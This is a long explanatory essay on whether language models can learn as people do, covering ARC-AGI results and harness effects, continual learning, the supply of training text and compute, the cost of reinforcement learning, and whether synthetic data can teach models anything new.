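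## Whether language models can learn new things as people do

Someone who takes a job that no textbook covers usually learns it from the work. A new clerk who watches a colleague deal with two complaints can then deal with another, and still remembers how a week later. If a reply makes a customer angrier, the clerk writes the next one differently.

The clerk learns from few examples, retains what they learn, and learns from the consequences of their actions. A system could have one of these abilities without the others, but arguments about whether language models "really" learn often treat them as one.

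Language models have limited versions of all of them. In-context learning needs only a few examples, but developers normally freeze a model's parameters before release, so the model itself keeps nothing from a conversation after it ends. Reinforcement learning, which teaches from consequences, usually stops before release too. Critics of the third premise think more scale won't remove these limits because they come from the method.

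### How much text a model needs

The BabyLM Challenge is a competition to train language models on at most 100 million words, roughly the number an English-speaking child has encountered by age 13. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, interviewing Karpathy in October 2025, said Meta's Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At three quarters of a word per token, that is about 11 trillion words, or about 110,000 times as many as the child has encountered.

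Llama 3 also knows far more than any 13-year-old, including much law and medicine, so some of that text went toward knowledge the child doesn't have. Learning grammar seems to take much less text. In the first BabyLM competition, in 2023, the winning entries did better on its tests than some models trained on trillions of words. The tests covered mostly grammar and basic comprehension, so they don't show that 100 million words are enough to train a model to program well.

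Sutskever thinks the remaining gap is fundamental. In *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview with Patel from November 2025, he says that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning that what they learn in one setting helps them less in another. He compares a student who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique with one who practices for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. Sutskever thinks models resemble the first, because developers collect every competition problem they can find and then generate more.

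This would help explain why a model can excel on a hard test but, when asked to fix a bug, introduce a second one, and then bring back the first when asked to fix the second. Sutskever suspects that developers make the problem worse by choosing reinforcement learning tasks that resemble the tests they want their models to do well on.

One reply is that people have had pretraining too, through evolution. Karpathy points out that a zebra can run within minutes of being born, which it can't have learned by practice. He calls pretraining "crappy evolution", a practical way to reach a starting point from which a system can learn other things.

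Patel objects that evolution can't have passed on much finished knowledge, because the genome is too small to hold it. He puts the genome at three gigabytes, or one byte for each of its roughly three billion letters. DNA has only four different letters, so two bits are enough for each, which brings the total down to 750 megabytes. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at the usual precision. So evolution must have supplied something more compact, such as a good way of learning.

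Sutskever accepts that evolution may explain why people learn to drive so quickly, since their ancestors needed good vision and movement for millions of years. But those ancestors didn't need to program, so if people also learn programming from relatively little practice, he told Patel, they probably have a better general method of learning. This seems right, but it doesn't mean that neural networks can't use the same method. Sutskever himself believes it can be reproduced, though he says this may be difficult if neurons do more computing than researchers assume.

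Pretraining may also give models a way to learn. Karpathy thinks it both fills the model with facts and builds the internal procedures behind in-context learning. He would like to keep the procedures and remove most of the facts, because models rely on memory when a problem is unusual. For example, when he wrote a small chatbot program in 2025, coding models kept trying to replace his own method of coordinating several processors with the standard one. He guesses that a "cognitive core" without the excess knowledge might need only a billion parameters, which would be surprising if intelligence came from size.

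If pretraining takes the place of both evolution and childhood, a comparison with people should include how much experience a trained model and an adult each need to learn something new, as well as the number of words a person encounters by age 13.

### Puzzles with a few examples

Chollet's ARC puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, test this directly. Each task shows usually about three pairs of colored grids, in which the same hidden rule turns the input grid into the output. For example, every input might contain green outlines, and every output the same outlines filled in with yellow. The test-taker then gets a new input and must produce the output grid with every cell correct. The rules use only ideas that nearly everyone has, such as objects, counting and symmetry. The organizers keep some tasks private so that developers can't train on them.

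Scaling up pretraining alone raised scores very little. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored only about 5% in 2024, after an enormous increase in scale. In December 2024, a preview of o3, which OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with far more inference compute. OpenAI had included much of the public practice set in its training data, so the model had seen the format before, though not the private tasks.

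ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, made the puzzles harder by combining several rules or making one rule depend on another part of the grid. The released version of o3 scored 3% in May 2025. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 92.5%.

These results are strong evidence that language models can infer a new rule from a few examples. They are weaker evidence against Sutskever's account of the overtrained student, because developers can generate unlimited practice puzzles. A model that solves a new puzzle from three examples might have trained on a million other puzzles first. It would then be much less intelligent than its score suggests under Chollet's definition, which accounts for how much experience a skill took to acquire.

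### Learning from consequences

Rich Sutton would object to language models even if they needed no more text than a child does. In *Richard Sutton*, an interview with Patel from September 2025, he argues that a model learns what a person would say in a situation, whereas an intelligent agent learns what will happen if it acts. An agent can check its predictions against what happens. Imitating text provides no such check, because the training defines what is likely to come next but not what would be a good thing to do.

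Sutton also thinks that intelligence requires goals. Patel suggested that predicting the next token is a goal. Sutton replied that a predictor doesn't influence the tokens that arrive, so its predictions don't achieve anything in the world.

Sutton's description fits pretraining well, but reinforcement learning rewards a model for finding a proof or writing a program that works. He grants that a model can have the goal of finding a proof, but says this is closer to planning, because the consequences of each step follow from known rules, while an agent in the physical world has to discover consequences by trying things. The difference is real, but it leaves a much narrower objection about the settings in which models have pursued goals, and developers could change those settings.

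Patel asked why experience couldn't be added to an existing language model. Sutton, citing the bitter lesson, answered that starting from human knowledge could work in principle, but in practice researchers get too attached to it. AlphaZero, for instance, learned Go without any human games and beat AlphaGo, whose early versions were trained on them.

Karpathy's experience suggests the opposite. At OpenAI he worked on Universe, an early project in which agents had to learn to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. They pressed keys more or less at random and almost never earned a reward. Karpathy says developers now train such agents successfully by starting from a language model. Go doesn't have this problem because every game has a winner, even if both players move at random. Most useful work is more like operating a web page than like playing Go, which is a good reason to begin with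 imitation.

Patel and Sutton also disagreed about how people learn. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt and safely prepare a seal in the Arctic, so young hunters have to copy their elders. Sutton accepts this but considers it a small addition to the trial and error that people share with other animals. He thinks understanding a squirrel would get researchers almost all the way to human intelligence. But most definitions of general intelligence concern things squirrels can't do, and learning from other people may matter a great deal for those things.

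Even researchers who like reinforcement learning for language models find it wasteful. Suppose a model makes a hundred attempts at a problem and three reach the right answer. Training then strengthens every step in those three, including mistaken ones the model later abandoned. Karpathy calls this "sucking supervision through a straw". A person would look back and decide which steps had helped.

Sutton's remedy is a value function, a running estimate of how well things are going. A chess player who loses a piece knows that something went wrong before the game ends. In temporal difference learning, which Sutton helped invent, each change in the estimate serves as a reward or penalty for the moves just made. Transformer notes that the brain's dopamine system appears to use the same algorithm. Sutskever also expects value functions to help language models, but mainly by making reinforcement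 learning faster. He thinks they could learn the same things without one, given more compute.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, tests much of what Sutton thinks is missing. It was designed by ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet co-founded to run these tests. The player gets a turn-based game with no instructions or stated goal. The player has to try actions, see what they change, work out what counts as success, and plan how to get there. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols.

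When the ARC-AGI-3 test was released, the best score by a leading model was 0.5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the test's standard conditions and 99.9% under conditions that used OpenAI's own memory features, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The number of actions matters as well as the score, because it measures how much experience of a game the player needed. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and calculated the median number of actions among those who completed each level. With OpenAI's memory features, Astra used fewer actions than the median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after models could finish the games.

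In another setup, Astra could also write and run programs. For the maze game, it began with a program for finding routes, added rules for combat, and then modeled how the patrols moved. It wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened in the game. This behavior is a counterexample, at least within one game, to Sutton's claim to Patel that language models are never surprised by events in a way that makes them change. The people in the tests had no such tools, so this setup can't be used to compare Astra's efficiency with theirs.

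Before playing the games, Astra had also been trained on far more text than any person has read, and perhaps on similar games. The action counts measure how quickly it learns a new game, but not how much training it needed to be able to learn that quickly.

### Why one model has two scores

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. It shows the model the current state of the game, passes the model's chosen action back to the game, and controls what the model can see of its earlier turns. The model has no memory between requests unless the harness provides one.

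ARC Prize's standard harness lets the model write notes and carry them through a game, but the model has to select what to preserve. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and summarizes the conversation when it grows too long. Both harnesses ran the same model.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
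| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* emphasizes that Astra with reasoning switched off beats its own best score on the standard harness by 34 points. With reasoning off, there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve, so much of the improvement probably comes from keeping a fuller record of the game.

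OpenAI had already found that memory mattered. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model got past the first level with the official harness, while GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with OpenAI's harness.

The standard figures are the right ones for comparing models. Many reports, including one by TNW, set Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, although the figures came from different harnesses. On the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, which is still a very large increase. The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, because people remember what they were thinking a moment ago without having to write it down.

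ARC Prize reports both scores but thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness. It calls Astra "meaningful progress towards generalization" but explicitly does not call it AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most situations in the world. Chollet reviewed ARC Prize's assessment before publication. In OpenAI's launch announcement, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize is more enthusiastic, describing a step change in how efficiently the model learns new environments.

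### Remembering after the conversation ends

Neither harness changes Astra's parameters. The model can learn a game's rules in twenty moves, but without the record of those moves it would have to learn them again.

Karpathy considers this one of the main reasons models can't yet replace an employee. He compares the prompt to working memory and the parameters to a "hazy recollection" of something read a year ago. People seem to move some of the day's events from one to the other while they sleep, and language models have no equivalent. He told Patel that fixing this and other weaknesses would take about a decade, which Fortune (2025) described as sobering for the industry. He based the estimate mostly on intuition from 15 years in the field.

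Patel compared the storage behind the two kinds of memory. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 has about 0.07 bits of parameter storage for each token of its training text. When it processes a prompt, it stores about 320 kilobytes per token, some 35 million times as much. This ratio measures storage rather than learning, because a token chosen from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most 17 bits of new information, and the rest of the 320 kilobytes holds intermediate results that the model computed from it. Still, the figures help explain why a model answers questions about a chapter in its prompt much better than questions about a book in its training data.

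The simplest remedy is to keep everything in the prompt, or to have the model write notes for itself and read them later. Patel suggests that models might learn to do this well if reinforcement learning rewarded them for results that depend on many sessions. Karpathy is doubtful, since the model would still start every session from the same parameters.

Notes work well for facts, such as a client's preferences, but less well for skills, such as playing the violin, which people don't learn by taking notes. Sutton adds that developers can't supply this knowledge in advance, because the world is too large and every job has its own people and habits. If notes turn out to be enough, present methods can provide lasting memory with some improvement, but if skills have to be stored in the model's parameters, developers need a reliable way to update those parameters after release.

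In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT had a language model learn new information from notes it wrote itself. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model a Wikipedia passage and had it write down what followed from the text. They then trained the model briefly on the passage and the notes, and tested it with questions about the passage without showing it either text. They also used reinforcement learning to train the model to write better notes, rewarding those that led to more correct answers after the update.

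Before any update, the model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly. Training on the passage alone raised this only to 33.5%, and adding the model's ordinary notes raised it to 39.7%. After reinforcement learning improved its note-writing, the model scored 47.0%, slightly better than with notes by the much larger GPT-4.1. This fits Karpathy's view that people learn from a book by working through the material in their minds, not just by reading the words. But the model still got more than half the questions wrong, on a kind of test that is easy with the passage in the prompt. When the team updated the model repeatedly, it gradually lost what it had learned from earlier passages.

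Changing a language model's parameters to fit new material damages what it learned before, because the same parameters store many different things. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Sutton has co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that never stop learning. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he considers forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backprop.

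The published evidence for that algorithm, continual backprop, concerns whether networks stay able to learn new tasks. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained networks on thousands of image-sorting tasks in succession. Ordinary networks got worse at learning new tasks, with accuracy falling from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th. Continual backprop prevented this decline by regularly resetting a few little-used units. Lifelong learning requires the ability to keep learning, but the results don't establish that the networks would remember the earlier tasks.

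Sutskever thinks the whole field has pursued the wrong goal, a system that can already do every job. He told Patel that a human being isn't an AGI in that sense, because people lack most of the necessary knowledge and learn it as they go. He imagines releasing something like a brilliant 15-year-old, which would then learn to be a programmer or a doctor. Copies in different jobs could also pool what they learned, which people can't do. Sutton likes the idea of pooling too, but warns that absorbing another network's learning could change a network in ways that destroy it.

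## Whether data, computing power and money will last

The fourth premise of the argument for scale is that there is enough data, compute and money to scale models as far as necessary. Nobody knows how far that is, but researchers can estimate how much further models could grow given the supply of text, chips and electricity. The supply of text seems to allow about one more tenfold increase in model size.

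### How much text there is

The best-known estimate comes from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022). The team, most of them at Epoch AI, revised the paper in 2024. They start from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion web pages. An average page in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. These figures imply about 440 trillion tokens. Because each figure is uncertain, the team ran a simulation over the plausible ranges, which gave a median of 510 trillion tokens and a range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

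Much of this text is spam, boilerplate or otherwise useless for training. Villalobos and colleagues assume that 10% to 40% is usable, based on experiments that measured how well models learned from filtered web text. That leaves roughly 50 to 200 trillion tokens. They multiply this by three to five because a model can learn from the same text more than once. In the revised edition, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate this "effective stock" at around 300 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's page on *Will we run out of data?* gives a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

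Training sets had been growing about 2.4-fold a year, and the largest published ones in 2024 had 10 to 15 trillion tokens. The team averaged a projection of this trend with a second projection, based on how much compute developers would have and the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. The median estimate was that a single training run would use the whole stock in 2028, with a range of 2026 to 2032. If developers train models on five times as many tokens per parameter to make them cheaper to run, that would happen about a year earlier.

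Because demand grows exponentially, errors in the estimated stock of text don't change the date it runs out by much. If demand grows 2.4-fold a year, ten times as much text would last only 2.6 years longer. Private messages and closed social platforms might bring the raw total to 3,000 trillion tokens, but Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this would delay the date by only a year and a half, and using it would be a grave violation of privacy. Paying people to write more doesn't look practical either. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

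The forecast's history is a reason to be cautious about its dates. The 2022 edition predicted that high-quality English text would run out by 2024, according to *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023). By the time the forecast was revised, other researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages could train models better than hand-picked collections, so there was more good text than there had seemed to be.

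Some kinds of text are already scarce. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) lists high-quality code, mathematics, medical text and most languages other than English. A developer could therefore run short of the text needed to teach a model a particular skill long before running out of web pages.

### What a model ten times larger would need

At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with ten times the parameters needs ten times the text and a hundred times the compute.

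| Parameters | Tokens needed | Training compute (operations) | Share of the 300 trillion stock | Passes over the usable text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 | 0.7% | Less than one |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | 7% | Less than one |
| 10 trillion | 200 trillion | 1.2 × 10^28 | 67% | 1 to 4 |
| 100 trillion | 2,000 trillion | 1.2 × 10^30 | 670% | 10 to 40 |

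*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, puts GPT-4 at about a trillion parameters. A model ten times that size would need most of the existing text, and another tenfold increase would require several times more text than exists.

The table assumes a model that uses all its parameters for every token. Many recent models use only a small fraction of them, which saves compute but seems to require more text per active parameter. The forum discussion *How To Update if Pre-Training is Dead* gives a rough estimate of 240 tokens per active parameter for a model that uses one parameter in 32. At that ratio, text would run short sooner.

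### Reading the same text again

How much the data shortage matters depends partly on how much models learn from repeated text. Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters and 900 billion tokens, some on fresh text and others on a smaller body of text repeated many times. An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens had only 0.5% higher loss than the same model trained once on 178 billion tokens.

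The loss curve is so flat that closing even this half-percent gap would take about 20% more compute, by the corrected Chinchilla formula. A developer who has only a quarter of the text they want would gladly use the extra compute.

Their fitted formula gives the amount of fresh text, D′, that would be worth as much as U tokens repeated R times after the first pass:

D′ = U + 15U(1 − e^(−R/15))

Four passes are worth 3.7 passes over fresh text. Sixteen are worth about 10.5, and even endless repetition is never worth more than 16.

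That formula probably overstates the value of many passes, because it implies that extra passes can stop helping but never do harm. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) directly compared training runs on repeated text with runs on fresh text. A token's second reading was worth 87% to 102% as much as a fresh token. At 20 tokens per parameter, the average value of the repeats fell to half after about five passes. Where the paper had a comparison, about a quarter of the runs on repeated text ended up worse than a model that had read the same text only once. Nearly all of these runs combined heavy repetition with little text per parameter.

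Chai and Xiong found that the loss from repetition grows with the number of extra passes divided by the number of unique tokens per parameter. A larger model therefore tolerates less repetition when the amount of text is fixed. In their tests on a billion tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. Developers face this problem if they want to keep enlarging models while the web stays nearly the same size. Chai and Xiong predict that, past a certain point, any way of using more compute on the same text makes the model worse.

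Both studies used models that are tiny by current standards, so their results don't give exact limits for a model with trillions of parameters. They do suggest that the 10-trillion-parameter model in the table could be trained adequately on repeated text. The 100-trillion-parameter model would need 10 to 40 passes over its text, which is almost certainly too many.

Better text can also substitute for more text. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models using combinations of public model recipes and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Newer collections reduced the compute needed for a given test score 12-fold, and newer recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. The runs used at most 10^19 operations, roughly a thirty-thousandth of GPT-3's training, and the tests were easy. Still, better selection from much the same web made a large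 difference, which a count of tokens doesn't measure.

### Why pretraining seemed to stall

In a talk in December 2024, Sutskever said that pretraining as we know it would end, because computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in 2025, seemed to confirm this. It used about ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute, and OpenAI had to spread the training over several clusters of machines because no single one was large enough. The notes collected in *GPT 4.5* list its price as $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, 15 and 10 times the price of GPT-4o. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI considered it worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

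GPT-4.5 may nevertheless have been about as good as scaling predicted. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow compared the eight text-only Llama 3 models. Meta released them within eight months, so they differ mainly in scale, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Extending their trend in benchmark scores to a tenfold increase in scale over GPT-4 predicts results no better than GPT-4.5's. On this reading, GPT-4.5 was a normal step up in scale that arrived when a cheaper way to improve models already existed.

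That cheaper way was reinforcement learning for reasoning. GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which would make it the first numbered GPT to use less than its predecessor. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains the decision with illustrative figures. Suppose a model costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to train further. With the new methods, $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of further training could match its performance. OpenAI might have applied the methods to a model of GPT-4.5's size, but it lacked the time and the experimental results, and its competitors were catching up.

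This account covers only the final training run. By Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI's total spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, much of it on experiments, so the smaller run did not mean that OpenAI had run out of compute. Epoch AI also expected the pause to be short, because compute for reinforcement learning could grow quickly only while it was a small part of the total. After that, developers would have to increase the whole budget again.

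### Evidence from 2026

OpenAI has since published some of the pretraining results that companies usually keep secret. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, reports the loss of the company's models on its own internal code, measured before any reinforcement learning. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for the newest models. Pachocki writes that a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics, and that losses fell steeply in 2026.

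The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads the chart as showing almost no improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, nearly three years later, then rapid improvement from GPT-5.3 onward. GPT-4.5 is the exception in the flat period, scoring about as well as the much later GPT-5.5. This supports tmychow's view that GPT-4.5's size made it better at prediction, even if customers didn't think the result was worth the price.

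The flat stretch may be partly an artefact. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4, and the chart may not correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so uncorrected figures would hide some of the progress made around that time. The change can't explain the fall in 2026, which came long afterwards. thezvi also reports that the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord worries more generally that the chart's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it, and notes that OpenAI admits the test text is small.

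These are measurements, but the company being measured chose and ran the test. The closest thing to an outside comparison comes from Microsoft, which got permission to use the same text and reported 0.819 for its model MAI-2. A second company has now used the test, but it was also evaluating its own model.

The figures are good evidence that pretraining improved again, but much weaker evidence that larger runs caused the improvement, since better data and algorithms could also have lowered the loss. OpenAI attributes the improvement mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, without saying how much each contributed. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomes the chart as support for what he had already been saying, but would like to see it plotted against training compute, which would help readers judge the case for scale alone.

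Magic, a much smaller company, does plot loss against compute. Its *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that a tenfold increase in compute lowered its model's loss by about 4% on private code and 6% on research papers it had held out of training. Magic also claims to match DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model with about a fiftieth of the compute. The company has an interest in making that claim, and its largest run is only around five times the size of GPT-3's. If the claim is even roughly right, better methods have recently helped more than any budget increase a developer could have afforded.

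### What reinforcement learning costs

If developers run short of text for pretraining, they could put more of their compute into reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own attempts at problems. Ord has argued that they can't keep doing this for long.

Reinforcement learning gives a model far less information per token than pretraining does. In pretraining, the model learns from every token. Picking one token out of 100,000 takes at most about 16 bits, but the model can already predict most of that, so in the Oxford Martin essay Ord estimates that it learns around 3 bits per token. This seems about right, since Chinchilla's loss of 1.94 works out at 2.8 bits. In reinforcement learning, the model may write 10,000 tokens and then learn only whether its answer was right. That result carries one bit if success and failure were equally likely, and less otherwise. If the model succeeds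 1% of the time, the average result carries 0.08 bits. The model therefore gets at least 30,000 times less information per token than in pretraining, and millions of times less on tasks that take a million tokens.

Ord notes that these are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that some bits are worth more than others. Knowing whether a proof works is more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hasty comment on a web page. Developers can also award partial credit. He guesses that reinforcement learning makes models much better at the tasks they practice, but brings fewer of the unplanned abilities that appeared with GPT-3 and GPT-4. If he is right, that matters a great deal for general intelligence.

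His other argument comes from two charts that OpenAI published with o1. Both show scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high school students. One plots the scores against the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other against the compute used to answer, called inference compute. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes, but the marks show that each covers about a 100-fold increase on a logarithmic scale. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord reads the scores off the charts and finds that a hundred times more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundred times more compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%.

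The second line is about half as steep, so the same gain takes twice as many factors of ten. A gain that takes 100 times more inference compute would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. A later chart for o3 fits this reasonably well, showing a rise from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

The figure of 10,000 is best taken as a round number, because the result depends heavily on how one reads the slope. If the rise from 33% to 66% is taken literally, a 60-point gain would need about 4,300 times the compute, while the o3 chart implies about 7,400 times. All these figures lead to the same practical conclusion. Low information per token doesn't explain the slope, because if reinforcement learning were always 10,000 times less informative, its curve would start later but rise just as steeply. To explain it, the inefficiency would have to get worse during training, which may happen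 as models learn to write longer answers.

Developers got good results anyway because they started with so little reinforcement learning. If it takes 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises total training compute by only 9%. Once the two are equal, which a chart from xAI suggested was already true of Grok 4 in July 2025, another tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times larger. Ord estimates that matching the gain from one GPT generation to the next would take a million times more reinforcement learning. For Grok 4, he calculates that this would mean replacing each of its 200,000 chips with five entire data centers. He concluded in October 2025 that cheap gains would end after one more tenfold increase, and that further gains would then have to come from longer answers, which cost more to produce.

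Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that the gains from reinforcement learning come largely through longer answers, but doubts Ord's estimate of how steeply performance rises with training compute, and doubts that the cost of longer answers will last. The estimated slope comes from a few points on charts without numbers, made when OpenAI had little reason to use this compute efficiently. Better algorithms can also change the slope. In one set of smaller experiments, the better of two training methods improved more than twice as fast as the other. Doubling the slope would reduce Ord's factor of 10,000 to 100.

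Scoring about 27% on FrontierMath took 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and 5 million in December. Later models cost more per token, so the total cost fell about threefold in those eight months. Across other tasks, Epoch AI very roughly estimates that the cost of a given level of ability falls 5- to 10-fold a year. A task that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it might cost $500 two years later. Some of the estimated fall may reflect small models that do better on benchmarks than in real use. More recently, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims that GPT-6.2 Sol outscored GPT-6 Astra on the company's own test of everyday tasks at about a seventh of the cost.

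The reply is convincing about cost, but it doesn't show that the slope for the leading models is any better than Ord thought, since nobody outside the companies has the data. The biggest change since he wrote is in pretraining. He assumed that it had stalled, which would have left reinforcement learning as the only source of progress, but OpenAI's losses suggest that it has not.

### Chips, electricity and money

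The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, although Epoch AI notes that most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's compute. Training one model on the whole stock of text, at 20 tokens per parameter, would take about 5 × 10^28 operations. That is about 100 times as much as GPT-4.5 used, if GPT-4 used around 5 × 10^25 operations, as Villalobos and colleagues report. At fivefold growth a year, a 100-fold increase would take a little under three years.

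A run that used all the text would cost between $125 billion and $160 billion at the prices Magic reports. Magic says it spent about $0.5 million on a run with half of GPT-3's compute and about $4 million on one ten times larger. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost about $500 million to train. Cheaper chips will bring the price down, but money would probably become a serious obstacle at around the same point as the supply of text.

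Villalobos and colleagues also list chip production, the efficiency of computing hardware and the supply of electricity as limits. American power grids were already struggling to meet demand from data centers in 2024, and new transmission lines often take many years to build. Allowing for such limits, they project that training compute will follow its historical trend until about 2030 and then grow more slowly. The forum post *Scaling of AI training runs will slow down after GPT-5*, published before GPT-5 came out, predicted that land, energy and building times would slow growth sooner. Growth did slow with GPT-5 itself, but this seems to have had more to do with reinforcement learning being a better use of resources.

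Money can buy more chips and power stations but not much more human-written text, because the amount of text on the web grows by between 0% and 10% a year regardless of spending. Language models can write far faster than people. OpenAI's models reportedly produced 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year, more than three times the words in Llama 3's training set. Villalobos and colleagues consider generated text one of the most promising ways around the shortage, though they found mixed evidence that it works outside subjects such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. If models can learn as well from generated text as from human writing, developers can overcome the shortage by paying for the computing power to generate more.

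## Whether a model's output can teach another model anything new

The obvious objection to training models on generated text is that a model knows only what it learned from its training data, so its output can't teach another model anything that wasn't in that data. A theorem from information theory seems to prove this.

### The data-processing inequality

Call the world W, the text people have written about it X, and the text that a model trained on X produces Y. The mutual information between two of these, written I, is the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The data-processing inequality is

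I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W).

If a model's output depends on the world only through its training data, the output can't contain more information about the world than the data did, though it may contain less. Sampling tokens at random doesn't add any, because random numbers carry no information about the world.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) points out that computers produce their random numbers by formula. Generated text is therefore a fixed function of the model, the prompt and the formula's starting number, and theorems imply that a fixed function can't meaningfully increase the total information in its input. Yet developers keep finding that training on generated data improves their models.

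The data processing inequality is correct. If nothing in the training text bears on the melting point of a new alloy, even indirectly, a model could write a million pages about alloys without revealing it. But the inequality compares the output with the teacher's training data, and a student model may have learned much less than that data contains. It also assumes that nothing except the training data affects the output, and it doesn't account for how much work it takes to extract information.

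### Four ways that output can help

In the simplest case, a teacher model's output contains information that the student model lacks. Finzi and colleagues measure how much the student can learn per token as the average number of extra bits needed to encode the teacher's output using the student's probabilities instead of the teacher's. Suppose the next word is either "Paris" or "Lyon", and the teacher gives "Paris" a probability of 90%. A student that gives it 10% can learn about 2.5 bits on average from the teacher's choice, while one that gives it 85% can learn only about 0.02 bits. For a model that trains on its own unselected output, the measure is zero, so on average it has nothing to learn.

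A person or a checker can add information by selecting among a model's outputs. If a model writes 100 answers and only one is right, identifying it takes up to 6.6 bits of information, which the person or checker supplies. When a chemist tests the reactions a model proposes and keeps those that work, the remaining text depends on the world through the experiments as well as through the training data, so the condition for the data processing inequality no longer holds. Reinforcement learning also selects among a model's outputs, by scoring them.

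A proof checker is different because it receives no information about the world. It helps by computing something that the model's training data only implied. A proof adds nothing to its axioms, since anyone with unlimited time could derive it from them, but a student with limited time can learn a great deal from reading it. Similarly, the rules of chess fit on a page, but after AlphaZero had played enough games against itself, its network contained megabytes of information about how to play well.

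Generated text can also cover rare cases more evenly. If one document in 10,000 describes a particular drug interaction, a student trained on 10,000 random documents has a 37% chance of never seeing it. A teacher that has learned about the interaction can write fifty examples. Gwern points out that some important mistakes, such as letting a dead character speak, barely affect the loss on ordinary text. A developer could help with this by generating stories in which it constantly matters who is alive. But someone has to know which cases to ask for, and the teacher has to write them correctly.

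### What a learner with limited compute can extract

Finzi and colleagues argue that the classical measures mislead people about synthetic data because they assume a learner with unlimited computing power. Their alternative, epiplexity, measures how much structure a limited learner can find. Consider every program P that can assign probabilities to the data X within a fixed amount of computing time, and choose the one that minimizes

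|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

The first term is the length of the program in bits, and the second is the average number of bits needed to encode the data using the program's probabilities. For the best program, the first term is the epiplexity, and the second is the part that still looks random to this learner. A picture with its pixels shuffled has a large second term and almost no epiplexity, because it contains almost nothing to learn.

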